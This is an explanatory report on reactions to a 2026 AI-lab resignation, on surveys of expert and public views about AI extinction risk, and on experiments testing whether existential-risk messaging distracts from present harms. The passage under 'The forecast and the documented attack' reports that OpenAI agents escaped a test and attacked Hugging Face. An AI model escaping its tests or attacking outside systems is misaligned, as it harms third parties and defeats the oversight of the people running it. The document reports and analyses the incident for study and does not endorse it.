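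A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence either way about whether he was right. The model also describes how beliefs spread, but many people on X shared the thread to attack it. Angry replies from large accounts presumably added to the 173 million.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a further cause in their newsletter, Normal Tech: readers learned that people who run AI companies put a high probability on disaster and build the technology anyway. That is a puzzle as well as a warning, and Hubinger's reply made it more puzzling because it came from someone who was staying. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the safety community was desperate for a news event after a frustrating summer, and that its response was so unanimous that people wrongly thought it was coordinated.

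These explanations fit together quite well. Coxon arranged publicity, people who shared his beliefs helped him at once, and the summer's news had made strangers more willing to listen. The record supports each of these statements, but not the claim that a funder or an advocacy group planned the resignation. X is probably best placed to explain the rest, because its records should show which shares brought in most of the views.

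### The backlash

Sacks, like Sanders with his bill, had his main argument ready before the thread appeared. Ten months earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed "propaganda money", largely from effective altruists, for public hostility to AI.

Other reactions were milder. Jensen Huang said he admired Coxon's courage, but he questioned the claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Around the same time, the White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

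Tyler Johnston, who campaigns for more accountability from AI companies, set out to find who was behind the criticism. In his study for the publication Model Republic, he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the case against AI safety groups. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR. Versions of these arguments already existed, but each became much more common after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks critics attacked METR because Amodei had mentioned it in his essay of 12 September.

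According to Johnston, an overlapping network of accounts produced or boosted much of this material. He links them to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, *All-In*, and three political groups: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Separate reporting supports one of those links. Months earlier, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* had described Innovation Council Action as a group with Sacks's blessing that planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterms.

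Johnston concludes that the charge of running a concerted campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". That is fair, but his evidence then has the same weakness as theirs. He shows that people with ties to industry said similar things at the same time. The safety groups did too on the evening of 8 September. On each side, a shared opinion and a big news event are enough to explain the similar statements.

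His method may make the web look tighter than it is. He searched for accounts that were pushing particular arguments, so the results can't show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. Investors and their allies also post about AI more than most people do, so they would probably dominate any such sample even without coordinating. One of the nine lines, that existing liability law can replace new regulation, is an ordinary policy position that someone could hold without wanting to attack anyone.

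Some of the busiest critics had no known connection to the industry. Johnston names Brian Roemmele; Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger"; and, on the left, Jim Stewartson. Stewartson dismisses safety fears as hype that the companies promote, which is nearly the opposite of the tech right's complaint that those fears will stifle the companies.

In an earlier article, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) found suspicious similarities between posts in which more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked a bill on chip exports to China. This is a better kind of evidence because shared opinion explains matching wording less easily than matching subjects, though people do copy each other. A study that compared the wording of both sides' posts from September in the same way would be more informative than either side's map of who knows whom.

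People also disagree about whether the backlash worked, even those who worry about AI. Johnston thought it was succeeding in many ways. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that "the usual suspects" were getting diminishing returns from "the usual tactics".

### The forecast and the documented attack

Seven weeks before Coxon resigned, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. By late August, outside investigators had described the incident in a 91-page report. Narayanan and Kapoor write that it drew only "a smattering of headlines" and "orders of magnitude" less attention than Coxon's resignation and predictions later did. They see this as a sign of a warped media environment that favours existential risk over better-founded concerns.

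"Orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least 100, which the available numbers can't confirm. The view counts available here are for Coxon's thread and other resignations, not for any post about the attack. Major outlets did cover the attack. The links accompanying Shapira (2026), *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, an episode of a talk show about AI risk, include reports on OpenAI's attack from Fortune, CNBC and Scientific American.

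The gap looks much smaller than a hundredfold among politicians. The Stanford Review reports that Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure and cited the attack in his press release. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an amended bill on frontier AI later the same day. The employees' letter followed within a week. Coxon's thread drew more politicians and stronger language, but the bill Sanders promoted with it was older than the thread.

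The best indirect evidence comes from the pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Shor reported that AI rose as much on voters' list of priorities in one week of September as in the previous year, which included the attack on Hugging Face. The public therefore seems to have noticed the resignation more than the attack, though that week probably also included Amodei's essay and the replies from Altman and Musk, and their effect can't be separated from Coxon's.

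A proper count would cover the same outlets for the seven days after each event and include only articles that deal with the event in the headline or first paragraph. It would count an agency story once, however many sites carried it. Articles about both events would need a separate category, because reporters kept citing the attack to explain why Coxon was worried. Some of the attention that Narayanan and Kapoor credit to the forecast was therefore attention to the attack, which had happened seven weeks earlier.

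If the count showed a large gap, the type of danger would be only one possible reason for it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hacks are in the news every day and that this one did no known harm to ordinary people. Coxon's story was also about an identifiable young man who had given up a lot of money, while the July story began with a company's account of a failed test. Sharma warned of a world in peril and got about 1 million views, so a warning of catastrophe does not guarantee a large audience.

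### Who got the attention next

At least one person followed Coxon's example. Robert O'Callahan, who was working on a new generation of AI chips at Google, resigned because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Mowshowitz quotes his announcement, but O'Callahan did not become famous.

Much of the new interest went to people who had been warning about AI for years. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After the thread, a meeting he had planned with one member of Congress drew about six, who asked how much time was left and what they should do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already convinced Casar, the co-sponsor of Sanders's bill. On 30 September, Chris Painter of METR testified to the Senate about incidents involving AI agents, according to links in Shapira's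 *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

The argument came up in the midterm elections. In November Amodei, the head of the company Coxon had left, used his second essay to reject a pause, which Coxon had said might be necessary.

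## What experts and the public believe: surveys

In September 2026, the news carried senior researchers' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger put it at more than 10 percent within a decade. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* reported an estimate of about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. By November, some well-known figures were warning of catastrophe within months. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats that timing as an outlier, since most people who fear such outcomes expect them in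 a few years. Surveys of AI researchers give some idea of how common these views are in the wider field.

### The odds researchers give

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) presents the latest survey, which her team ran in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, says the team invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. Ten percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

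In one question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers put the probability at 10 percent or higher, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or higher.

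Individual estimates reach the public more often than these distributions do. The table adds Geoffrey Hinton's figure from NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and a forecasting tournament's result from IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | About 3% | Extinction from AI this century |
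| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dying as a result of superintelligence |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | "Doom" |

Hubinger's figure resembles the median researcher's but is a much stronger claim. It covers only everyone dying within ten years, while the survey question had no deadline and included futures in which people survive but have no power. The researchers the public heard in September were therefore more pessimistic than most of their field. However, a quarter of the field had put the broader risk at 25 percent or more almost two years earlier, so they were not isolated.

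News reports have tended to omit the second half of the question. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the previous round, from 2023, all gave some version of a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

The median doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent a year later, but this overstates the change. People answer such questions in round numbers like 5 and 10, so the median can jump from one to the other when the share answering 10 or more rises from just under half to just over half. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed report on the 2023 round, had already reported that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent, depending on the question.

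### Who replied and how well they had thought about it

A 10 percent response rate leaves plenty of room for bias. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. If their true share of the field is *p*, their share of the replies is

2*p* / (2*p* + 1 − *p*) = 0.51, so *p* ≈ 0.34

In that case, only a third of the field would hold the view that half of respondents expressed, and the true median would be below 10 percent.

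Grace's team has tried to prevent this. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and the team paid respondents. About 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions on extinction annoyed them. Only about 10 percent said they took a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little", the median was still 5 percent.

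This is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers inflated the result. But it raises a doubt about what the number means, because one of the options was "I can't remember thinking about this". An expert in image recognition who has never considered human extinction and answers 5 percent may just be guessing. Other answers suggest that many respondents were. They gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same chance to the full automation of all occupations only by 2098. Portfolio notes that the survey team can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

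Grace accepts that the forecasts are not very reliable, but argues that they are still useful because people often claimed that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows otherwise. That more modest conclusion is well supported. But the survey probably includes too few people from the frontier labs, which publish less than they used to at the six venues, so it is of little help in judging Jacob Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believed.

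### What researchers worry about first

A team at University College London (UCL) asked a different question and publicised a result that sounds like the opposite. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports on a survey from June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, or about 4 percent. (The paper's figure of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey.) The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, with up to three categories per answer.

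| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a write-up for general readers, team member Karanam answers "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because someone who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe can still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. The category is also narrow, but adding the answers about alignment and control, disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears brings the share to at most 12 percent, still a small minority.

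O’Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. AI Impacts replies that the UCL survey had a lower response rate and left out 20 percent of the completed questionnaires. Both complaints are fair, but when AI Impacts asked about specific scenarios for the next 30 years, its respondents ranked the dangers in much the same order as UCL's did. Some 83 percent found the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 77 percent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and only 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

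Other groups of experts also name many different dangers. In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries over three rounds, letting them revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. According to IDM, 26.8 percent of the specialists put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns from a list of 24 risks, making it the most common choice. They also judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the study's 10 percent is hardly comparable to Hubinger's, because it counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cause that much damage.

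O'Donovan and colleagues contrast the 3 percent of researchers whose main worry is existential risk with the prominence of that risk in the media. But Allaham and colleagues found it in only about 7 percent of the news articles that reported harm from AI up to October 2024. An article's mention and a researcher's main worry are not directly comparable, but the figures give no sign that news coverage at the time was badly out of proportion to researchers' worries. The mismatch is more likely to be in who becomes famous, since warnings about people misusing chatbots rarely get 173 million views.

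### Whether researchers want to slow down

Researchers disagree about the pace of AI much more than the public statements of 2026 suggest. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In December 2024, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent a slower one. The share who chose a much slower pace had risen from 5 to 9 percent in a year. Researchers agreed far more about safety research, with 72 percent in favour of increasing it.

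The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, a month after Coxon resigned. Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, says that nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what is probably the same survey and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Opinion may well have moved since 2024, but Cybernews recruited its sample and worded its questions differently, and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about 10 points even if it is random. Nearly half of the respondents still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

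Concern about the pace also exists outside AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people who have worked in national security (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of them put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. They answered before the resignation, but the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the survey.

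### Why experts disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how much experts know about the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports on a survey of 111 AI experts, many of whom were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the main ideas of AI safety. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources. The experts who were least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about AI risk.

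This correlation could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, but it could equally mean that people who are already worried are more likely to read them. People who dismiss astrology also tend to know little about it, and that doesn't show that studying it would persuade them. Finding out which explanation is right would require giving unconvinced experts the arguments and seeing whether they changed their minds.

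Researchers also disagree about the more basic question of whether very powerful AI is coming at all. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 76 percent thought it unlikely that scaling up existing methods would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person across most tasks. In the UCL survey, researchers' main worries varied with whether they considered AGI inevitable. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5 percent of those who did and 1 percent of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2 percent and 10 percent, respectively.

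New evidence should settle some of this, but some of that evidence is private. In November 2026, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could have helped competitors. A sceptic at a university can't check METR's conclusion and has little reason to accept it.

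### How experts and the public differ

The public is more pessimistic about AI than the people who study it. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 56 percent of AI experts, but only 17 percent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, as Portfolio reports. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar gap in Britain. Nine percent of the researchers they surveyed thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public in a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics.

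But many experts who see high benefits in AI also see high risks. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found 40.9 percent "ambivalent", their term for people who see both. Only 21.2 percent of the public gave such answers. The news usually assigns these two beliefs to opposing camps.

Experts and the public largely agree on which dangers matter. The UCL researchers and the British public had the same top three concerns: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers' fourth concern was reduced social contact, and the public's was worse customer service. In Pew's American surveys, 66 percent of the public and 70 percent of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. They differed much more on job losses, which highly concerned 56 percent of the public but only 25 percent of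 experts.

Experts and the public also differ on extinction. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53 percent of the 1,770 American adults YouGov surveyed for Yahoo News in October 2025 thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Only 26 percent of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave even a 25 percent chance to a broader set of outcomes, so if "likely" means at least an even chance, no more than 26 percent could have agreed with that majority. Some people may call a 20 percent chance "somewhat likely", which would narrow the gap. The comparison still suggests that public opinion on extinction is closer to the views of the most alarmed researchers than to those of the typical researcher.

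Neither the public nor experts much trust the people who speak most about AI safety. In Pew's surveys, 59 percent of the public and 55 percent of experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Similar shares, 62 and 53 percent, doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively. Most of the UCL researchers thought industry had too much influence over research priorities, and two-thirds wanted to hold the people who create AI systems responsible for the effects. An executive's warning may therefore get a great deal of attention from an audience that doubts the executive's motives.

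### Concern and salience over time

Pew has the most useful series on concern. It asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022. It rose to 52 percent by August 2023, then stayed almost level, at 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025.

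However, when Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about half a percent name AI or advancing technology, or about five people in a sample of 1,000. If the true share doubled to 1 percent, another poll of that size could easily miss the change, because the margin of error is about as large. Gallup's question can therefore show that AI is far from the top of the list, but not whether it is slowly rising.

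David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, ranks 39 issues by their importance to voters, which makes movement in the middle of the list visible. According to Mowshowitz, Shor said AI ranked 22nd, about level with crime, after the September jump he reported on this list. A rise as large as the previous year's may still be small if little changed that year, and Shor didn't give its size.

In the same readings, 64 percent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80 percent expected it to cause widespread job losses within ten years. These figures are compatible with AI's 22nd place and with Gallup's half a percent. Every voter could be worried about AI, and Gallup would still record zero if they all ranked it fifth, behind prices, health care, immigration and the state of democracy.

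YouGov's 53 percent and Shor's 64 percent come from different questions, so the gap doesn't show that fear of extinction had grown. YouGov asked adults whether AI would destroy humanity, while Shor asked voters whether it could pose a threat, which is easier to agree with. The importance voters gave AI relative to other issues clearly did change in September. That change fits agenda-setting better than persuasion, since most people had already told pollsters a year earlier that they thought AI might end humanity.

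By the start of that October, a national poll had also found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. NDTV cites another poll, by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for tighter regulation. It found that 83 percent wanted to regulate AI or slow it down, a group that ranges from people who want safety labels on chatbots to people who want to shut down the labs. Even so, both figures are far above the 34 percent of researchers who preferred a slower pace in December 2024, and the events of the following two years probably explain only part of the gap.

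### What a poll can show about a cause

A before-and-after poll can show that opinion changed between two dates if the pollster asks similar samples the same question. With 1,000 people in each poll and opinion near 50 percent, chance is an unlikely explanation only for a change of more than about 4 points. The poll can't separate the effect of one event from the effects of others in the same period, so Shor's September jump can't be credited to Coxon's thread alone.

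A better design uses a survey that happens to be under way when the news breaks. Jordi Muñoz, Albert Falcó-Gimeno and Enrique Hernández describe it in *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (2020). The researcher compares people interviewed just before the event with people interviewed just after it, so other causes have only hours or days to change opinion, instead of months. A pollster who was interviewing on 8 September 2026 could still do this for Coxon's thread. The comparison requires the two groups to be alike, and they often aren't, because people who are easy to reach answer first.

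Even a clean measurement of a change would leave its cause open. Suppose concern depends on the warnings people hear, their own use of AI and their fears about jobs:

Δconcern = *a* × Δvoices + *b* × Δuse + *c* × Δjobs

Here Δ is the change in each quantity, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the strengths of the three effects. Two polls measure only the left-hand side. If concern rises by 6 points while all three causes increase, warnings could explain all 6 points or none of them. The 2023 jump in Pew's series is hard to interpret for roughly this reason. Between the two polls, millions of people tried ChatGPT, newspapers ran stories about lost jobs, and famous scientists signed the pause letter and the extinction statement. Concern then stayed flat, which is hard for any of the three causes to explain, since warnings, use and talk of job losses all continued.

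Comparing people within a single poll doesn't solve the problem, because people choose what they listen to. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard University audience that answered a version of AI Impacts' question before and after an event on AI existential risk. Their median answer before the event was already in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. In a national poll, such people would report both great fear and heavy exposure to warnings, but much of the fear may have come before the warnings. People who use AI aren't reliably less afraid of it, either. In the YouGov poll where most people thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful.

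Asking people what changed their minds is not a very reliable way to find out. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) and found that people often name a plausible cause for their opinions and overlook the actual one, which the experimenter had secretly varied.

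## Whether hearing one view changes minds: experiments

An experiment can show whether a warning changes people's minds, which a poll cannot, because the researcher randomly assigns what each person reads. If one group reads about extinction, another reads about biased software and a third reads nothing, any later difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the reading. Researchers have run few such experiments on AI risk. The largest set tests the common complaint that people who warn of catastrophe distract everyone from the harm AI already does.

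### The distraction argument

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist who wrote the paper on language models with Gebru, made this complaint in *Scientific American* in 2023. They wanted people to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype", and objected that too many AI publications come from company labs or from academics with a lot of industry funding. A *Nature* editorial that year similarly called talk of existential risk fearmongering and "not constructive", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial.

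The strongest version of the argument is that readers, reporters and regulators have limited time. Extinction is easy to picture and hard to disprove, so it tends to get more of that time than documented harms, which often fall on people with little power. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a scholar in the arts and humanities says that writers such as Tegmark and Bostrom tell wonderful stories, but that a risk that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one. Talk of extinction may also suit AI companies, since nobody can sue them over a system they haven't built.

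The argument combines three claims. The first is that people who hear about extinction become less concerned about present harms. The second is that news stories about extinction displace stories about present harms. The third is that funders and governments divert money and policy attention from current dangers to distant ones. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, senators could spend a whole hearing on extinction while voters still worried about their jobs.

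### Three experiments with headlines

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about opinion in experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

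Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the tone would be the same across topics. One group saw five headlines about existential risks, another saw five about immediate risks such as discrimination and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none.

Participants then rated capability (how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it), likelihood (the chance that the problem would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). The February experiment used only the capability question, which Hoes and Gilardi later decided mixed likelihood and impact.

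Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. With that many tests, three or four would on average pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The table therefore gives the p-values they adjusted for the number of tests. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Each row shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating.

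| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
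| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading five headlines made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect is modest, but it shows that hearing a view can change minds. The same headlines did not make people think AI less capable of immediate harm. In February they raised that rating too, by nearly two-thirds as much, which is the opposite of what would happen if talk of catastrophe distracted people from immediate harm. Someone who learns a new reason to fear a technology may well become more suspicious of it in general.

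The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in May, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The fall did not recur in June, when the estimate was +0.11 with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45. Those figures imply a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40. The larger June experiment is therefore compatible with a small fall, but not with one the size of May's. The results might differ because half of the May participants were British, and because each person in May rated only one statement of each kind, while those in June rated them all.

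Participants in June also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. This was partly expected, because biased decisions and misinformation already exist. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. This suggests either that people take misinformation very seriously or that many of them give the highest rating to anything that sounds bad.

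On this evidence, the claim about opinion is probably wrong, at least for brief exposure. But each participant saw five headlines once, while a real reader may see hundreds over several years. The rating scales also let participants rate every concern highly. A person who has to choose which petition to sign or which candidate to support may drop a concern they would still rate 8 out of 10. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings and a petition in the earlier experiments, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

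### Space in the news and time in government

Hoes and Gilardi's design cannot test the claims about news and policy, because topics did not have to compete for space. Participants who read about extinction did not miss an article about facial recognition that they would otherwise have read. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, draws the same conclusion: the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

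*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) evaluates each premise of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms. On policy, for example, it considers whether politicians really focus on future AI, whether talk of existential risk caused that focus, and whether the focus could draw them away from current harms. It concludes that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported", partly because attention to immediate concerns held steady or grew as discussion of existential risk increased.

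That evidence is useful but weaker than it seems, because attention to present harms might have grown even more without the talk of extinction. The answer also depends on whether researchers count the articles on present harms or measure their share of all AI coverage. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in a normal week, 20 of them on present harms. After a dramatic warning it runs 130, of which 18 are on present harms. Their share has dropped from 20 to about 14 percent, which looks like serious crowding out, but readers have lost only two stories. News organisations publish more about a subject when it becomes exciting, so the number of stories is probably the better measure.

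Up to late 2024, extinction featured in only about 7 percent of articles reporting harm, so it can't have displaced much other coverage across the news as a whole. Displacement is more plausible on front pages and evening broadcasts, which have less room to expand. A researcher could test this by counting stories on present harms in the weeks before and after events such as the pause letter or Jacob Coxon's resignation.

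It is harder to study whether AI safety diverts money from other work on AI. A donation to research on runaway AI takes money from work on biased software only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work, and many donors to AI safety came from effective altruism and might have bought malaria nets instead. A trade-off is more likely in officials' time. The Bletchley Park summit had one agenda, so a session on the risks of frontier models used time that could have gone to other subjects.

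Arvind Narayanan has given up part of the argument. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He no longer believed the claim about policy either, because the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts, beginning with President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they were unwilling to work together. He evidently still believes something like the claim about news, given what he and Sayash Kapoor wrote about the attention Coxon's forecast received.

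### Which warnings people say would move them

Changing how people rate a risk is easier than getting them to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

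They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. In its simplest form, the score of a theme is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children did almost as well as each other, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Messages about weapons did moderately well. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth of six themes. Mental health did poorly mainly because of a single message about an AI therapist that made a patient doubt what was real.

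The method forces people to choose, which Hoes and Gilardi's scales did not, but its scores only compare themes with each other. Each question requires one "most" and one "least" from four messages, even from someone who would happily sign a petition about any of them. The scores therefore balance out at zero, and some theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. The result shows that warnings about extinction motivate people less than warnings about jobs do, but not that they fail to motivate anyone or put people off.

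Trippenbach and colleagues go further and call existential risk an ineffective theme. They attribute this to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage most with what they can relate to their own lives. These tendencies are well known in psychology, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that they affect how people react to AI. The study also used only three messages about existential risk, and a better-written one might have been more effective.

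Staff at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote the study. They take catastrophe seriously and want the public to demand rules that would also reduce the risk of extinction. They recommend campaigning first on jobs and children, then directing the resulting public pressure towards safety tests, audits and liability, which could cover every kind of AI risk. They concede that such a campaign might produce only age limits on chatbots.

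They were mainly worried about extinction themselves and had no obvious reason to want it to score low, which makes the low score more credible. But their advice complicates the distraction argument. Campaigners who follow it will talk more about present harms and less about extinction, so audiences will hear about jobs from people who are mainly worried about something else. Anton Leicht made a similar complaint about advertisements that a safety group ran against a congresswoman.

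The huge audience for Coxon's warning eleven months later doesn't refute the message test, because watching a warning is different from acting on it, and the test used short statements that weren't tied to a person or a news event. A 2023 study, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, suggested that vivid stories raise concern about AI, particularly when they show the danger through individual people. Trippenbach and colleagues found that storytelling worked less well than a plain statement of the risk, at least for jobs and children, so vividness alone may not be enough.

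The public may also have changed. In the survey described in Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Americans list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and those who mention AI count as aware of the risk. According to its update, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share had risen by ten points after the summer of 2026. The earlier survey had 300 respondents. If the later one was the same size, chance could explain a difference of about 7 points but probably not 10. "Aware" is a misleading label, because the question measures something closer to salience. A person who knows the argument well but considers nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous counts as unaware.

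### Whether it matters who gives the warning

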